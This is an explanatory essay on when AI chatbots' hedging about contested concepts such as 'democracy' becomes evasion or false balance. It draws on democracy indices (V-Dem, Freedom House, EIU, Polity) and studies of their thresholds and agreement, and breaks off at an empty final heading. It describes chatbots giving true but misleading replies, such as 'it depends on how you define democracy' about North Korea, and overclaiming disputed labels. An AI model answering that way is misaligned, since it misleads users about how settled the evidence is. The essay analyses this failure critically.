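# When hedging on contested concepts becomes false balance in AI answers

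## What does it mean for an answer to depend on a definition?

A question is definition-dependent if its answer could change with the meaning given to a word in it. "Is North Korea a democracy?" and "Is India a democracy?" both look like examples, since political scientists disagree about what a democracy is. An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may give both questions the same careful-sounding reply, "It depends on how you define democracy." That reply can be the beginning of a good answer about India, but it is misleading about North Korea.

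North Korea holds elections. On 15 March 2026, its citizens voted for deputies to the Supreme People's Assembly, which AFP's *North Korea election sees 99.99% turnout* (2026) calls a "rubber-stamp legislature". State media reported that the ruling Workers' Party and its partners won 99.93% of the vote and every seat, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Kim Jong Un Sweeps North Korea Polls With 99.93 per cent Mandate* (2026). DW's *North Koreans go to 'polls'* (2014) reported that voting in the 2014 election was compulsory and that each district had a single candidate.

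North Korea would count as a democracy only under a definition that didn't require any chance of voting the government out. Researchers who measure democracy don't use such a definition. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares seven leading approaches to measuring it. They differ in many ways, but all start from free and fair elections, and all readily separate Norway from North Korea. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly report of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, puts North Korea in the lowest of its four classes, "closed autocracy".

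Whether North Korea is a democracy depends on how you define democracy, but only in the trivial sense that every answer depends on what the words mean. Whether Paris is in France depends on what "in" means. People usually mention a dependence only when they think it makes a difference, so a reader who is told "It depends on how you define democracy" will wrongly conclude that North Korea is a democracy under some respectable definition, even though the statement itself is true.

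Competent people do reach different answers about India, and it helps readers to know that. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of the Economist Group, gives the country 6.96 out of 10, which places it among the "flawed democracies". *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, describes it as "a multiparty democracy" but rates it only "Partly Free". Nord and colleagues class it as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds multiparty elections but lacks the freedom needed to make them democratic. The reply that the answer depends on the definition is still incomplete, because it doesn't say which definitions lead to which answers. It may also be wrong about the cause of the disagreement, since people can disagree about India for reasons unrelated to definitions.

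### Four sources of disagreement

Two people who give opposite answers to the same question may disagree about what a word means, what the facts are, where a threshold lies, or values, and each kind of disagreement needs a different caveat.

The simplest case is an answer that depends on what a word means. In a classroom example from the University of Hong Kong's *Verbal disputes*, two teachers argue over who the best student is. One says Cindy, thinking of the highest average grade, and the other says Betty, thinking of the largest number of A grades. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a general account on which a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. A useful caveat includes each meaning and the answer under it, so here it would say that Cindy has the better average and Betty has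 more A grades. The teachers would then have nothing left to argue about. Saying only "It depends what you mean by best" points out the ambiguity but omits the answers the listener wanted.

A dispute over facts can look like a dispute over a definition. In Chalmers's example, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer disagree about what he did, not about what "murderer" means. Part of the argument over India's democracy is also factual. Freedom House records that opposition leaders accuse the country's election commission of unfairly deleting large numbers of voters from the rolls, and that government officials reject the charge. No definition of democracy will show who is right. A helpful caveat here states what is in dispute, who disputes it and what evidence there is. Blaming the definition would mislead the reader about the source of the disagreement.

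People who agree on what a term means and on the facts can still give different answers if they use different thresholds. *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, published by The Common Sense, lists the cut-offs EIU uses to classify countries by score: above 8 is a full democracy, 6 to 8 a flawed democracy, 4 to 6 a hybrid regime, and below 4 an authoritarian regime. Romania moved from hybrid regime to flawed democracy when its score rose from 5.99 in 2024 to 6.11 in 2025, which EIU attributes to strong turnout in two national elections. If the cut-off between those two classes were 6.5, Romania would have been a hybrid regime in both years.

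The threshold deserves separate treatment from meaning, even though it could be counted as part of it, because the two kinds of disagreement call for different answers. People who mean different things by a term are talking about two different properties, and the reader needs to hear about both. If they disagree only about the threshold, they are talking about the same property, and the reader needs the score, the threshold and the margin of error. The margin can be wide. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but they place 21 of those countries in a "grey zone" where measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. By their estimate, the number of democracies could be anything from 74 to 95.

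When a word praises or condemns, a dispute over its use also involves values. Two people can agree on everything that interrogators did to a prisoner, know that "torture" has a narrow sense and a broad one, and still argue over whether to use the word. Chalmers points out that this matters in politics, since what a community agrees to call torture or terrorism changes its attitude to the act. "Democracy" is a term of praise, so governments want it applied to them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such words "essentially contested concepts". If an elected majority strips the courts of power, whether that is democratic depends partly on how one weighs majority rule against individual rights. Calling such a dispute semantic would be inaccurate and a little insulting to both sides, so a good caveat sets out the facts they both accept and openly presents the rest as a judgement about what matters.

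Real arguments mix these sources, and Chalmers separates them with what he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the contested word and see whether they still disagree about anything. Without the word "planet", people arguing about Pluto have hardly anything left to disagree about, which suggests that their argument was verbal. People arguing about whether Simpson was a murderer would still disagree about a great deal without the word "murderer", starting with whether he used the knife. The method can fail when a word is so basic that nothing else in the language can replace it, as in Chalmers's example of a language whose only moral word is "good". But people can replace "democracy" with talk of ballots, courts, newspapers and police.

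The method leaves very little to dispute about North Korea. Nobody who accepts the reports of the March 2026 election thinks voters could have removed the ruling party. For India, it leaves open whether the voter rolls were fair, how free the press is, and whether that is free enough. Freedom House gives India 4 out of 4 for free and fair national elections, but only 2 out of 4 each for independent media and freedom of assembly. Nord and colleagues call a country a democracy only if it has satisfactory freedom of expression and association as well as fair elections. So a reader who accepts every one of Freedom House's marks, but has a stricter idea of how much freedom is enough, could still say India is not a democracy. Another reader could say the same because of the voter rolls.

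Chalmers argues that whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the parties already agree about as well as on the sentence they dispute. The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, so a model that attaches a stock caveat to every question containing the word "democracy" will misdescribe many disagreements.

### Hedges, caveats, evasions and false balance

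People often use "hedging" for everything a speaker does short of a flat answer. Four terms keep the cases apart.

A hedge is any wording that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "arguably". It is a fault only when the evidence supports more commitment than the speaker shows. A legitimate caveat is a true qualification that is relevant to the answer or its use. An evasion is a reply that withholds an answer the evidence supports. False balance means presenting positions as comparably supported when they are not.

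Romania shows the difference. EIU now classes it as a flawed democracy, by a small margin, and Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral democracy outside their grey zone. Here are four replies to "Is Romania a democracy?":

- A hedge: "Romania is arguably a democracy."
- A legitimate caveat: "Yes, though one well-known index puts it only just above the line, at 6.11 where the line is 6."
- An evasion: "That depends on how you define democracy, a question scholars have long debated."
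- False balance: "Some experts consider Romania a democracy, while others consider it a dictatorship."

The hedged reply leans towards yes, but a reader cannot tell whether "arguably" refers to the fairness of the vote, the state of the courts or the word itself. The reply with the caveat gives an answer, a reason for caution and a number that anyone can check. Every word of the evasion is true, so evasions like it are hard to catch by fact-checking. The last reply misstates expert opinion, at least judging by these two sources. Even in 2024, when Romania scored just under 6, EIU called it a hybrid regime, not an authoritarian one.

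Evasion and false balance often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model can evade a question by changing the subject, without mentioning any opposing sides. It can also describe a lopsided debate as even and still give the right verdict, which leaves the reader with a wrong idea of how secure that verdict is.

To tell which of the four a reply is, one has to compare it with the evidence, because wording alone will not settle it. "It depends on how you define democracy" is an evasion when the question is about Romania, but it can open a legitimate caveat about India if the speaker then gives the definitions and the conclusion each one leads to.

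### The opposite error

Training a model to stop evading may lead it to overclaim, which means stating a disputed classification as plain fact. One example is "India is an electoral autocracy." Nord and colleagues do classify India that way, and they do not consider it a borderline case, since it lies outside their grey zone. But the sentence omits that EIU and Freedom House, each using its own rules, count India as some kind of democracy.

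Some Indians resent the label. In Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026), a commentator calls it "one-sided" and part of a fashion among liberal political scientists in the West. An opinion column is weak evidence that a classification is wrong. The assessments of two other organisations that score countries are much better evidence that it is disputed. They count equally against the opposite overclaim, which is calling India the world's largest democracy without mentioning that a major research project disagrees.

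Attribution usually fixes the problem and adds only a few words. "Nord and colleagues class India as an electoral autocracy" is true even if one disagrees with the classification. The attribution must also be exact. V-Dem's steering committee officially endorses the project's main indices but not the fourfold classification built on them, so "V-Dem's official position is that India is an autocracy" goes too far. Attribution can also mislead where there is no real dispute. "According to V-Dem, North Korea is an autocracy" suggests that others disagree, which is close to false balance.

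### Why democracy makes a good test

Among the many political words with disputed definitions, "democracy" is unusual because many research teams have written their definitions down as rules, applied them to most of the world's countries and published the results. It is hard to think of a comparable record for "art" or "justice". Freedom House scores 195 countries and 13 territories on 25 indicators, each worth 0 to 4 points, and India's total fell from 76 in 2005 to 62 in 2025. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts and covers 202 countries and territories. Readers can check whether an answer depends on the definition by swapping one published definition for another and seeing whether the verdict changes.

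The test is imperfect because the teams differ in their scoring methods as well as their definitions. Our World in Data explains that some rely on country experts, some on their own researchers, and one mostly on easily observed features, such as whether several parties compete. When two teams disagree about a country, their definitions are one possible reason among several.

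## How do researchers define and score democracy?

In *V-Dem Comparisons and Contrasts with Other Measurement Projects*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2017) treat "rule by the people" as the core that all definitions of democracy share, and add that scholars disagree about almost everything beyond it. To decide whether India or Romania is a democracy, a research team has to define what democracy requires and write rules that coders can apply. If the rules produce a number, the team also has to choose the score at which a country counts as a democracy.

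### From contested elections to thick definitions

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known minimal definition of democracy in 1942. It requires only that politicians compete for the people's vote, according to Boix, Miller and Rosato in *A Complete Dataset of Political Regimes, 1800-2007*. The political scientist Adam Przeworski later spelled out what real competition involves, and Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2009) build on his account in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*. They define a democracy as a regime that fills its government offices through contested elections, in which the opposition has some chance of winning office. A contested election requires uncertainty (nobody knows the result beforehand), irreversibility (the winner takes office) and repeatability (such elections recur at regular, known intervals). The definition leaves out courts, newspapers and even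 who may vote.

Robert Dahl, another political scientist, thought this was not enough. He kept the word "democracy" for an ideal that no country fully reaches and used "polyarchy" for the real systems that come close. Polyarchy requires both contestation and participation, meaning real competition and a broad electorate. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) lists the six institutions Dahl had in mind: elected officials, free and fair elections, freedom of expression, alternative sources of information, freedom to form associations, and inclusive citizenship. The list includes freedoms because an election gives voters little control over their rulers if the opposition cannot organise or the press cannot criticise.

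Thicker definitions add still more. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe four that V-Dem measures on top of electoral democracy:

- Liberal democracy protects individuals and minorities from the state and from the majority, through civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive.
- Participatory democracy has citizens who take part between elections too, for instance in civil society groups and referendums.
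- Deliberative democracy reaches decisions through respectful, reasoned discussion rather than emotional appeals or coercion.
- Egalitarian democracy keeps gaps in health, education and income from stopping people using the political rights they hold on paper.

They also name a majoritarian principle (the majority must be able to carry out its will) and a consensual one (the majority must not disregard minorities). They could not find a defensible way to measure either in full.

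Scholars who prefer the minimal definition mostly defend it as a research tool. Cheibub and colleagues argue that if democracy means a system whose rulers answer to the ruled, researchers cannot investigate whether democratic governments serve their voters, because such governments do so by definition. Boix and colleagues give a possible example of this kind of problem. Earlier studies had linked middling scores on Polity, an older democracy measure, to the outbreak of civil war, but Vreeland argued that the link arose because Polity's scoring already took political violence into account.

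The main objection to the minimal definition is that it counts governments as democratic even if they hold elections they have no intention of losing. Lührmann and colleagues argue that rulers are accountable only if they fear defeat, and that a law permitting several parties does not create that fear. Cheibub and colleagues could reply that their own definition also requires uncertainty. The remaining dispute is over how much freedom of speech and association an election needs before its result is really uncertain, and whether that freedom is part of the definition of democracy or one of democracy's causes. The research argument for leaving it out of the definition matters little to someone who asks a chatbot whether India is a democracy, since that person is not doing statistical analysis and may well want to know about the press.

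All these definitions require contested elections. Cheibub and colleagues accept that elections are necessary but not sufficient under thicker definitions. Coppedge and colleagues, who measure five varieties of democracy, write that they "would not call a regime without elections 'democratic' in any sense".

### Measures that sort countries into classes

Cheibub and colleagues turn their definition into four rules, and a country must satisfy all of them:

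1. Voters choose the chief executive, or a body that voters elected does so.
2. Voters elect the legislature.
3. More than one party competes in the elections.
4. Power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office.

Anyone with a reference book can check the first three. An election with a single party or a single list of candidates fails the third, regardless of turnout.

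The alternation rule is meant to separate ruling parties that keep winning because voters like them from those that hold elections only because they know they will not lose. The two can look alike, so Cheibub and colleagues classify them by what happened when the ruling party did badly. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost the 1993 election and stepped aside. They therefore count Japan as a democracy for the whole period, which means its classification for 1970 depends partly on what its rulers did in 1993. When Malaysia's ruling party fell short of an absolute majority in 1969, the government declared a state of emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the constitution, so they count Malaysia as a dictatorship.

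Where a ruling party has never lost an election, as in Botswana when Cheibub and colleagues wrote, the rule cannot show whether the party wins through popularity or control. They code such countries as dictatorships but flag them as possible mistakes, so that other researchers can recode or drop them. In their view, each flagged country is either a democracy or a dictatorship, but the evidence has not yet shown which. They stress that the flag does not mean "half-democratic".

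Boix and colleagues, whose dataset goes back to 1800, use three conditions:

1. The executive comes to office through direct or indirect popular elections and answers to voters or to a legislature.
2. The elections for the legislature (or for the executive, if voters choose it directly) are free and fair.
3. A majority of adult men has the right to vote.

Imperial Germany had competitive legislative elections and universal male suffrage, but it fails the first condition because its chancellor answered only to the emperor. Boix and colleagues therefore code it as authoritarian until 1919.

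They call an election free if the ballot offers a choice, and fair if there is no fraud and the incumbents do not abuse their power so badly that the opposition cannot win. They treat a change of government as strong evidence of both but do not require it. Sweden counts as a democracy from 1933 to 1976 although the same party stayed in power. Kyrgyzstan in 2005–06 counts as an autocracy although power changed hands, because of the violence around the change and the oppressive rule that followed. Coding these cases takes judgement, and Lührmann and colleagues object that nothing in the method corrects for a coder who judges badly. They also criticise Cheibub and colleagues, whose rules need almost no judgement, because the existence of two legal parties hardly guarantees real competition.

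Boix and colleagues admit that their suffrage threshold, half of adult men, is "in some sense, arbitrary", but requiring either full male suffrage or votes for women would have left only a handful of democracies before the First World War. New Zealand was the first country to let women vote, in 1893. To apply the threshold to Chile, which allowed only literate people to vote, the researchers used census data and counted the condition as met from 1909–10, when a majority of Chilean men could read.

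The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which the political scientist Svend-Erik Skaaning codes, avoids a single line of this kind by giving each combination of institutions its own class. Our World in Data's *Democracy* (2026) describes eight, from the bottom up:

- Non-electoral autocracy: citizens elect neither the chief executive nor the legislature.
- One-party autocracy: some citizens vote, but have only one choice.
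- Multiparty autocracy without an elected executive: legislative elections offer a choice, but nobody elects the head of the government.
- Multiparty autocracy: voters have a choice for both, but the outcome is certain.
- Exclusive democracy: the outcome is uncertain, but only part of the population may vote.
- Male democracy: suffrage is comprehensive for men.
- Electoral democracy: suffrage is comprehensive for women as well.
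- Full democracy, or polyarchy: the country also protects the freedoms of expression, assembly and association.

The lowest class labeled "democracy" is the first in which election results are uncertain, which is Przeworski's condition, and the top class is close to Dahl's definition. Someone who disagrees with the labels can still use the data, because the classes are defined by which features a country has and lacks.

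### Polity, Freedom House and EIU

Many readers first see democracy measured as a numerical score. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026), written for the US Congress, presents four indices side by side: Freedom House, EIU, V-Dem and the German Bertelsmann Transformation Index. Scores can record smaller differences than a yes-or-no classification, but they are harder to interpret.

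The Polity scale runs from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to 10 (consolidated democracy). Its creators classify countries scoring 6 or higher as democracies, those scoring −6 or lower as autocracies, and those in between as "anocracies". Coppedge and colleagues point out in their 2017 comparison that, because Polity ignores suffrage, it rates the United States as fully democratic for all of the twentieth century and much of the nineteenth, including decades when women and most Black Americans could not vote. The series that Our World in Data describes ends in 2018, so it does not help with questions about the present.

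Freedom House aims to measure freedom, although many people read its results as a ranking of democracies. Political rights account for 40 of its 100 points and civil liberties for 60. It then weights the two totals equally to decide whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so a point for political rights counts for more than a point for civil liberties.

Freedom House uses a separate rule to decide which countries are "electoral democracies". Its *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026) requires at least 7 points for the electoral process, 20 for political rights overall and 30 for civil liberties. A country can therefore qualify with a total of 50 out of 100. Freedom House added the civil liberties requirement in the 2018 edition, making its definition more demanding without changing the term.

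Freedom House's two classifications give different counts. According to the advocacy group Democracy Without Borders, the 2026 edition classified 106 of 195 countries as electoral democracies but rated only 89 places Free, even though the second count also covered 13 territories. The question "How many democracies does Freedom House count?" therefore has no good answer unless the classification is specified.

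EIU uses the broadest definition of the three. Its 60 indicators cover elections, liberties, how much citizens participate, and whether the government can act on their behalf. Some of the evidence comes from opinion polls, but when Coppedge and colleagues examined the index in 2017, about half the countries had no such polls, so the answers came from experts' estimates or statistical imputation. They also noticed that EIU marks countries down for compulsory voting. Compulsory voting restricts individual freedom but raises turnout, so someone who values participation above all might give extra points for it. A score that looks like a measurement can therefore depend on a disputed value judgment.

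### V-Dem's formula

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is meant to measure polyarchy. It has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association, and freedom of expression together with alternative sources of information. At least five country experts usually rate each question that calls for judgement.

The difficult choice is how to combine the components. If each one is necessary, as the political scientist Giovanni Sartori held for defining attributes in general, the right operation is multiplication, because a zero anywhere then gives a zero overall. The right to vote is worth little if officials make up the results. If the components can partly stand in for one another, an average makes more sense. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote but could organise, protest and read a free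 press, with Italy under Mussolini, where people had none of those freedoms. A formula that treated restricted suffrage alike in both places would miss something. Having no strong reason to prefer either approach, they give each half the weight:

Index = ½ × additive part + ½ × multiplicative part

Additive part = officials/8 + suffrage/8 + clean elections/4 + association/4 + expression/4

Multiplicative part = officials × suffrage × clean elections × association × expression

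The additive weights sum to 1. Officials and suffrage weigh half as much as the others because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone.

Suppose a country scores 0.9 on four components but only 0.2 on clean elections. It has a wide franchise, legal parties and a fairly free press, and its government rigs the vote. The calculation goes as follows:

- The additive part is 0.9 × ¾ + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.725.
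- The multiplicative part is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.131.
- The index is half of 0.725 + 0.131, or about 0.43.

V-Dem's formula gives the country an index below 0.5, the usual threshold for democracy, even though the plain mean of its five scores is 0.76. A country that scored 0.76 on every component would have the same mean but an index of about 0.51, just above the threshold. With the same mean, a country that is moderately good at everything scores higher than one with a single serious failing.

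Coppedge and colleagues report that other formulas, including purely additive and purely multiplicative ones, correlate with theirs at between 0.94 and 0.99. This suggests that the choice of formula has little effect on comparisons between countries. It can still change whether a country counts as a democracy, because the formulas differ mainly in how high their scores are on average. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the rigged-election country would be a democracy if scored on the additive part alone (0.725) but not on the multiplicative part alone (0.131).

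The four thicker indices build on this one. Each combines the electoral score, P, with a score for its own principle, H:

Index = ¼ × P^1.585 + ¼ × H + ½ × P^1.585 × H

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent, 1.585, to fix one point on the scale. Raising 0.5 to that power gives one third, so a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect score for equality, for example, gets exactly 0.5 for egalitarian democracy. If its electoral score were zero, perfect equality would bring it only to 0.25, so equality cannot make up for missing elections.

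Lührmann and colleagues devised Regimes of the World, which V-Dem's yearly reports use to sort countries into four classes by their scores. A country is a democracy if it scores more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 4 for multiparty elections, more than 2 on a similar scale for free and fair elections, and more than 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index. Otherwise, it is an autocracy. A democracy is a liberal democracy if it also scores above 3 for transparent law enforcement and for men's and women's access to justice, and above 0.8 on an index of civil liberties and checks on the executive. An autocracy is an electoral autocracy, as the country with the rigged vote would be, if the law at least allows multiparty elections for both the executive and the legislature, and a closed autocracy if not.

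### Where the thresholds come from

This scheme uses three tests to decide whether a country is a democracy, but the 0.5 threshold alone nearly always gives the same result. Kasuya and Mori (2021), in *Re-examining thresholds of continuous democracy measures*, checked 18,649 country-years (one country in one year) and found only 23 exceptions.

Lührmann and colleagues call this threshold "admittedly arbitrary". They reason that a country above the midpoint is more democratic than not, and they added the two election tests as a safeguard. Kasuya and Mori searched the documents behind two older measures, Freedom House and Polity, and found no conceptual explanation for the cutoffs in either. Polity's makers also used their labels inconsistently. Their codebook called a country a "full democracy" from a score of 7 upwards, while their website kept the phrase for a score of 10. Lührmann and colleagues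 cite a count of at least 14 ways that researchers have divided democracies from autocracies using Freedom House's ratings, and at least 18 using Polity's scores.

Kasuya and Mori wanted to know what a country needs to pass the usual thresholds. They used three yes-or-no measures with written rules as benchmarks: those of Cheibub and colleagues, of Boix and colleagues, and of Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, the last of which requires a leadership chosen in reasonably fair, competitive elections. For each numerical scale, they calculated how often the classifications produced by every possible threshold matched the three measures, and kept the threshold with the most matches.

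| Measure | Scale | Conventional threshold | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 7 to 1 (1 is freest) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Polity | −10 to 10 | 6 | 5 |
| V-Dem | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

All three conventional thresholds are stricter than the best-matching one. Most countries score so far from any of these thresholds that moving the threshold doesn't change their label, but the label changes for 1,928 country-years in 140 countries.

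The 0.39 threshold is roughly where the minimal definition of democracy falls on V-Dem's scale, because the yardsticks use something close to that definition. This doesn't make it the correct threshold, since a person who thinks democracy requires a free press has good reason to set the line higher. When Kasuya and Mori repeated the exercise with the Lexical Index, the best match was 0.43 for electoral democracy and 0.66 for polyarchy. The usual threshold of 0.5 lies between them, so it corresponds to more than contested elections with universal suffrage but less than Dahl's full list.

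Part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.5 also comes from how the measures treat past restrictions on women's suffrage. Boix and colleagues count countries as democracies even if women could not vote, whereas V-Dem's formula gives those countries lower scores, which lowers the best-matching threshold. Kasuya and Mori got 0.48 with a version of the Boix measure that requires women's suffrage. The two versions of the Boix measure have classified every country the same way since 1971; Switzerland was the last country on which they differed. For a question about a present-day government, the conventional threshold of 0.5 is therefore closer to the minimal definition than the 0.39 suggests.

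A matching threshold is also right only on average. The country with the rigged vote scores 0.43, so it would pass a threshold of 0.39, but it would almost certainly fail Boix and colleagues' test for fraud. Many different combinations of strengths and weaknesses can produce the same score, which is one reason they prefer separate conditions to a threshold on the total score.

Zambia, like Romania in EIU's index, has changed class with hardly any change in its score. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* reports that the data at one point classified the country as an electoral autocracy from 1994 to 2004, with scores of 0.49, and as an electoral democracy from 2005 to 2007. Lührmann and colleagues mark V-Dem's grey zone by publishing a range around each score that contains 68% of the probability in V-Dem's statistical model. Macedonia scored 0.53 in 2016, but its range reached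 down to 0.48, so they labelled it "Electoral Democracy Lower Bound".

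## How far do the measures agree about actual countries?

People who ask whether a country is a democracy need to know whether the answer for that country depends on the definition. Researchers can check how often it does by counting how often two yes-or-no measures give a country the same label, or by calculating how closely two sets of scores correlate. Both methods show a great deal of agreement, though it is weakest for countries in the middle of the scale, which people have most reason to ask about.

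### Agreement on labels

Kasuya and Mori used three yes-or-no measures as benchmarks and calculated the share of country-years that each pair labels the same way. Cheibub and colleagues agree with Boix and colleagues on 95.1% of country-years and with Geddes, Wright and Frantz on 95.2%. Boix and colleagues agree with Geddes, Wright and Frantz on 94.7%.

As an illustration of what 95% means, take a year with 180 countries. Any pair of measures would disagree about nine of them. The three measures together would fail to be unanimous on more than nine, because different pairs can disagree about different countries. When three yes-or-no labels are not all the same, one of them differs from the other two, so each disputed country counts as a disagreement for exactly two pairs. The three disagreement rates add up to 15%, and half of that is 7.5%, or 13 to 14 countries out of 180. (This calculation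 assumes that all three measures cover the same country-years, which is only roughly true.)

Two measures would agree on some countries even if their labels had nothing to do with each other. A standard correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each measure classifies half the countries as democracies and the labels are unrelated, a quarter of countries would be democracies on both (½ × ½) and another quarter would be autocracies on both, so chance agreement would be 0.5. Observed agreement of 0.95 then gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.90, meaning the measures achieve 90% of the possible agreement beyond chance. The even split is an assumption, but if 80% of countries were autocracies on each measure, chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa would still be high, at about 0.84.

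The three measures use similar, fairly minimal conditions, so these figures are weak evidence about more demanding definitions. They also provide no evidence about the past decade, because none of the comparisons goes beyond 2015.

Overall agreement figures also mix easy cases with hard ones. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in their grey zone. If two measures agreed on every country outside that zone and disagreed on nine inside it, they would agree on about 95% of all countries but only 12 of the 21 in the zone, which is little better than a coin toss. Some real disagreements fall outside the zone, as with India, but the example shows that overall agreement can be high even when agreement on borderline cases is low.

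### Agreement on scores

The usual statistic for comparing numerical scores is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if plotting one set of scores against the other gives a straight rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Four widely used measures are V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, Freedom House, Polity, and an index by the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen that combines party competition with turnout. For 1972 to 2018, the correlations among them range from 0.82, between Polity and Vanhanen's index, to 0.92, between V-Dem and Freedom House. Across a much larger set of published measures, both yes-or-no and numerical, the median correlation between pairs was 0.83 in 2026.

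Correlations ignore differences in level. If one team scored every country 0.2 lower than another team, the correlation would be 1, but the two teams would count different numbers of democracies at the same threshold. Real measures differ in level, especially at the top. *Measuring Democracy* (Paldam, 2021) looks at 1,269 country-years with the maximum Polity score of 10. Freedom House also gave its best rating in 69% of them. V-Dem treats full democracy as an ideal, and no country in the data scored above 0.924. Differences at the top rarely change a yes-or-no answer, since a country with a 10 from Polity and a 0.88 from V-Dem is a democracy on both.

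Clear-cut cases also inflate the correlations. Most countries score near one end of the scale or the other, so any two measures that separate Norway from North Korea will correlate quite well. Paldam tested how much this matters by sorting yearly data for 139 countries by income and dividing them into thirds. Correlations among Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem's electoral index were between 0.90 and 0.93 in the whole sample and between 0.82 and 0.84 in the poorest third. Averaged over the three thirds, they were between 0.88 and 0.90. Paldam concludes that the ends of the scale have little effect. The test may understate that effect, because countries with similar incomes can still include clear democracies and clear autocracies. A stricter test would keep only the countries with middling scores.

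The measures have also agreed less in recent decades. The average correlation fell in the mid-1990s and stayed lower until about 2020, when it partly recovered. During those years more countries combined real elections with authoritarian practices, which makes them hard to classify. Among the four measures above, correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 in 1975 and from 0.76 to 0.95 in 2015. Vanhanen's index accounts for much of the change. Its correlation with V-Dem fell from 0.92 to 0.77, while the correlation between Freedom House and Polity fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

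Correlations are much lower when they cover only one country's history. For the United States, the median correlation between two measures is below 0.5, and some pairs come close to −1, which means that one score tends to rise when the other falls. The measures still rate the United States as broadly democratic, but they differ on when it became so and how democratic it was at different times. Small differences in scoring hardly affect a comparison of Norway with North Korea, because the gap between them is enormous, but they can dominate a comparison of the United States in two different years, when the gap is often small.

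### Swapping one measure for another

Political scientists use these scores to study what makes countries democratic, and their findings often depend on which measure they use. With the same predictors and the same country-years (nearly 130 countries from 1973 to 2017), income per head is a statistically significant predictor of democracy on V-Dem, Freedom House and Vanhanen's index, but not on Polity. Average years of schooling is a significant predictor only on Vanhanen's index. The choice of measure makes almost no difference in the data up to 1995, but from 1996 onwards, no two of the four measures lead to the same conclusion about every predictor.

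Counting significant results exaggerates the conflict somewhat. A predictor can be barely significant on one measure and just short of significance on another even if the two estimates are nearly the same. But some of the conflict is real. Between 2010 and 2018, Hungary's scores from V-Dem and Freedom House fell sharply while its Polity score stayed at the maximum.

These findings are compatible with correlations of 0.9 because the regressions take each country's previous score into account. The predictors therefore have to explain changes, and the measures differ more on changes than on levels. A chatbot has more reason to mention the choice of measure when asked whether economic growth makes countries democratic than when asked whether Norway is a democracy.

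### Is the agreement independent evidence?

Agreement about which countries are democracies can be worthless as evidence that the answers are right. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) imagine a rule that counts a country as democratic if the word "democratic" appears in its name. Everyone who applied the rule would get the same answers, including that North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, is a democracy.

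No serious measure works like that, but several measures could still share an error, partly because some are built from the same data. Most yes-or-no measures build on the dataset of Cheibub and colleagues, and several numerical indices include Polity's scores. The median correlation of 0.83 therefore partly reflects this overlap. Experts who score countries for different projects may also read the same newspapers and international reports, including one another's.

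Indices from the same project agree especially closely. In Paldam's data, the average correlation is 0.969 among V-Dem's five democracy indices and 0.884 between indices from different projects. V-Dem's egalitarian and liberal indices correlate at 0.98 despite their different definitions. Its electoral index and Polity have more similar aims but correlate at only 0.90. Paldam infers that differences between measures come less from what each team means by democracy than from how it makes its assessments.

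The evidence does not fully support this inference. V-Dem builds each of its thicker indices partly out of the electoral one, so they would correlate strongly whoever did the scoring. Freedom House's ratings for political rights and civil liberties are a better comparison because they come from separate questions. They correlate at 0.93, but Freedom House's political rights rating correlates almost as strongly (0.92) with V-Dem's electoral index. Paldam may still be partly right, in which case some apparent disputes about the definition of democracy come from two teams judging the same facts differently.

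In *Method Factors in Democracy Indicators*, Elff and Ziaja (2018) studied the influence of the source more directly. They applied confirmatory factor analysis to 23 indicators from EIU, Freedom House, Polity and V-Dem. This technique divides the variation in each indicator into parts, including one shared by all indicators of the same aspect of democracy, whoever produced them, and one shared by indicators from the same source, whatever they measure. Researchers call the second part a method factor. For example, if Freedom House's scores for elections and free speech are more closely correlated than other sources' scores for the same two subjects, the extra correlation is attributed to Freedom House's method.

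Elff and Ziaja found strong evidence of method factors in all four sources. These factors were strongest in yearly changes, while the sources agreed more on long-term averages. A one-year drop in a single index is therefore weak evidence that a country has changed, and a country's standing over a decade is much better evidence of what kind of government it has.

Method factors mostly make different sources' scores diverge, so they cannot explain why Freedom House, Polity and V-Dem agree as much as they do. But because of them, low scores for a country on all five V-Dem indices amount to little more than one opinion, while low scores from V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity come closer to three.

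### Does the rater's nationality matter?

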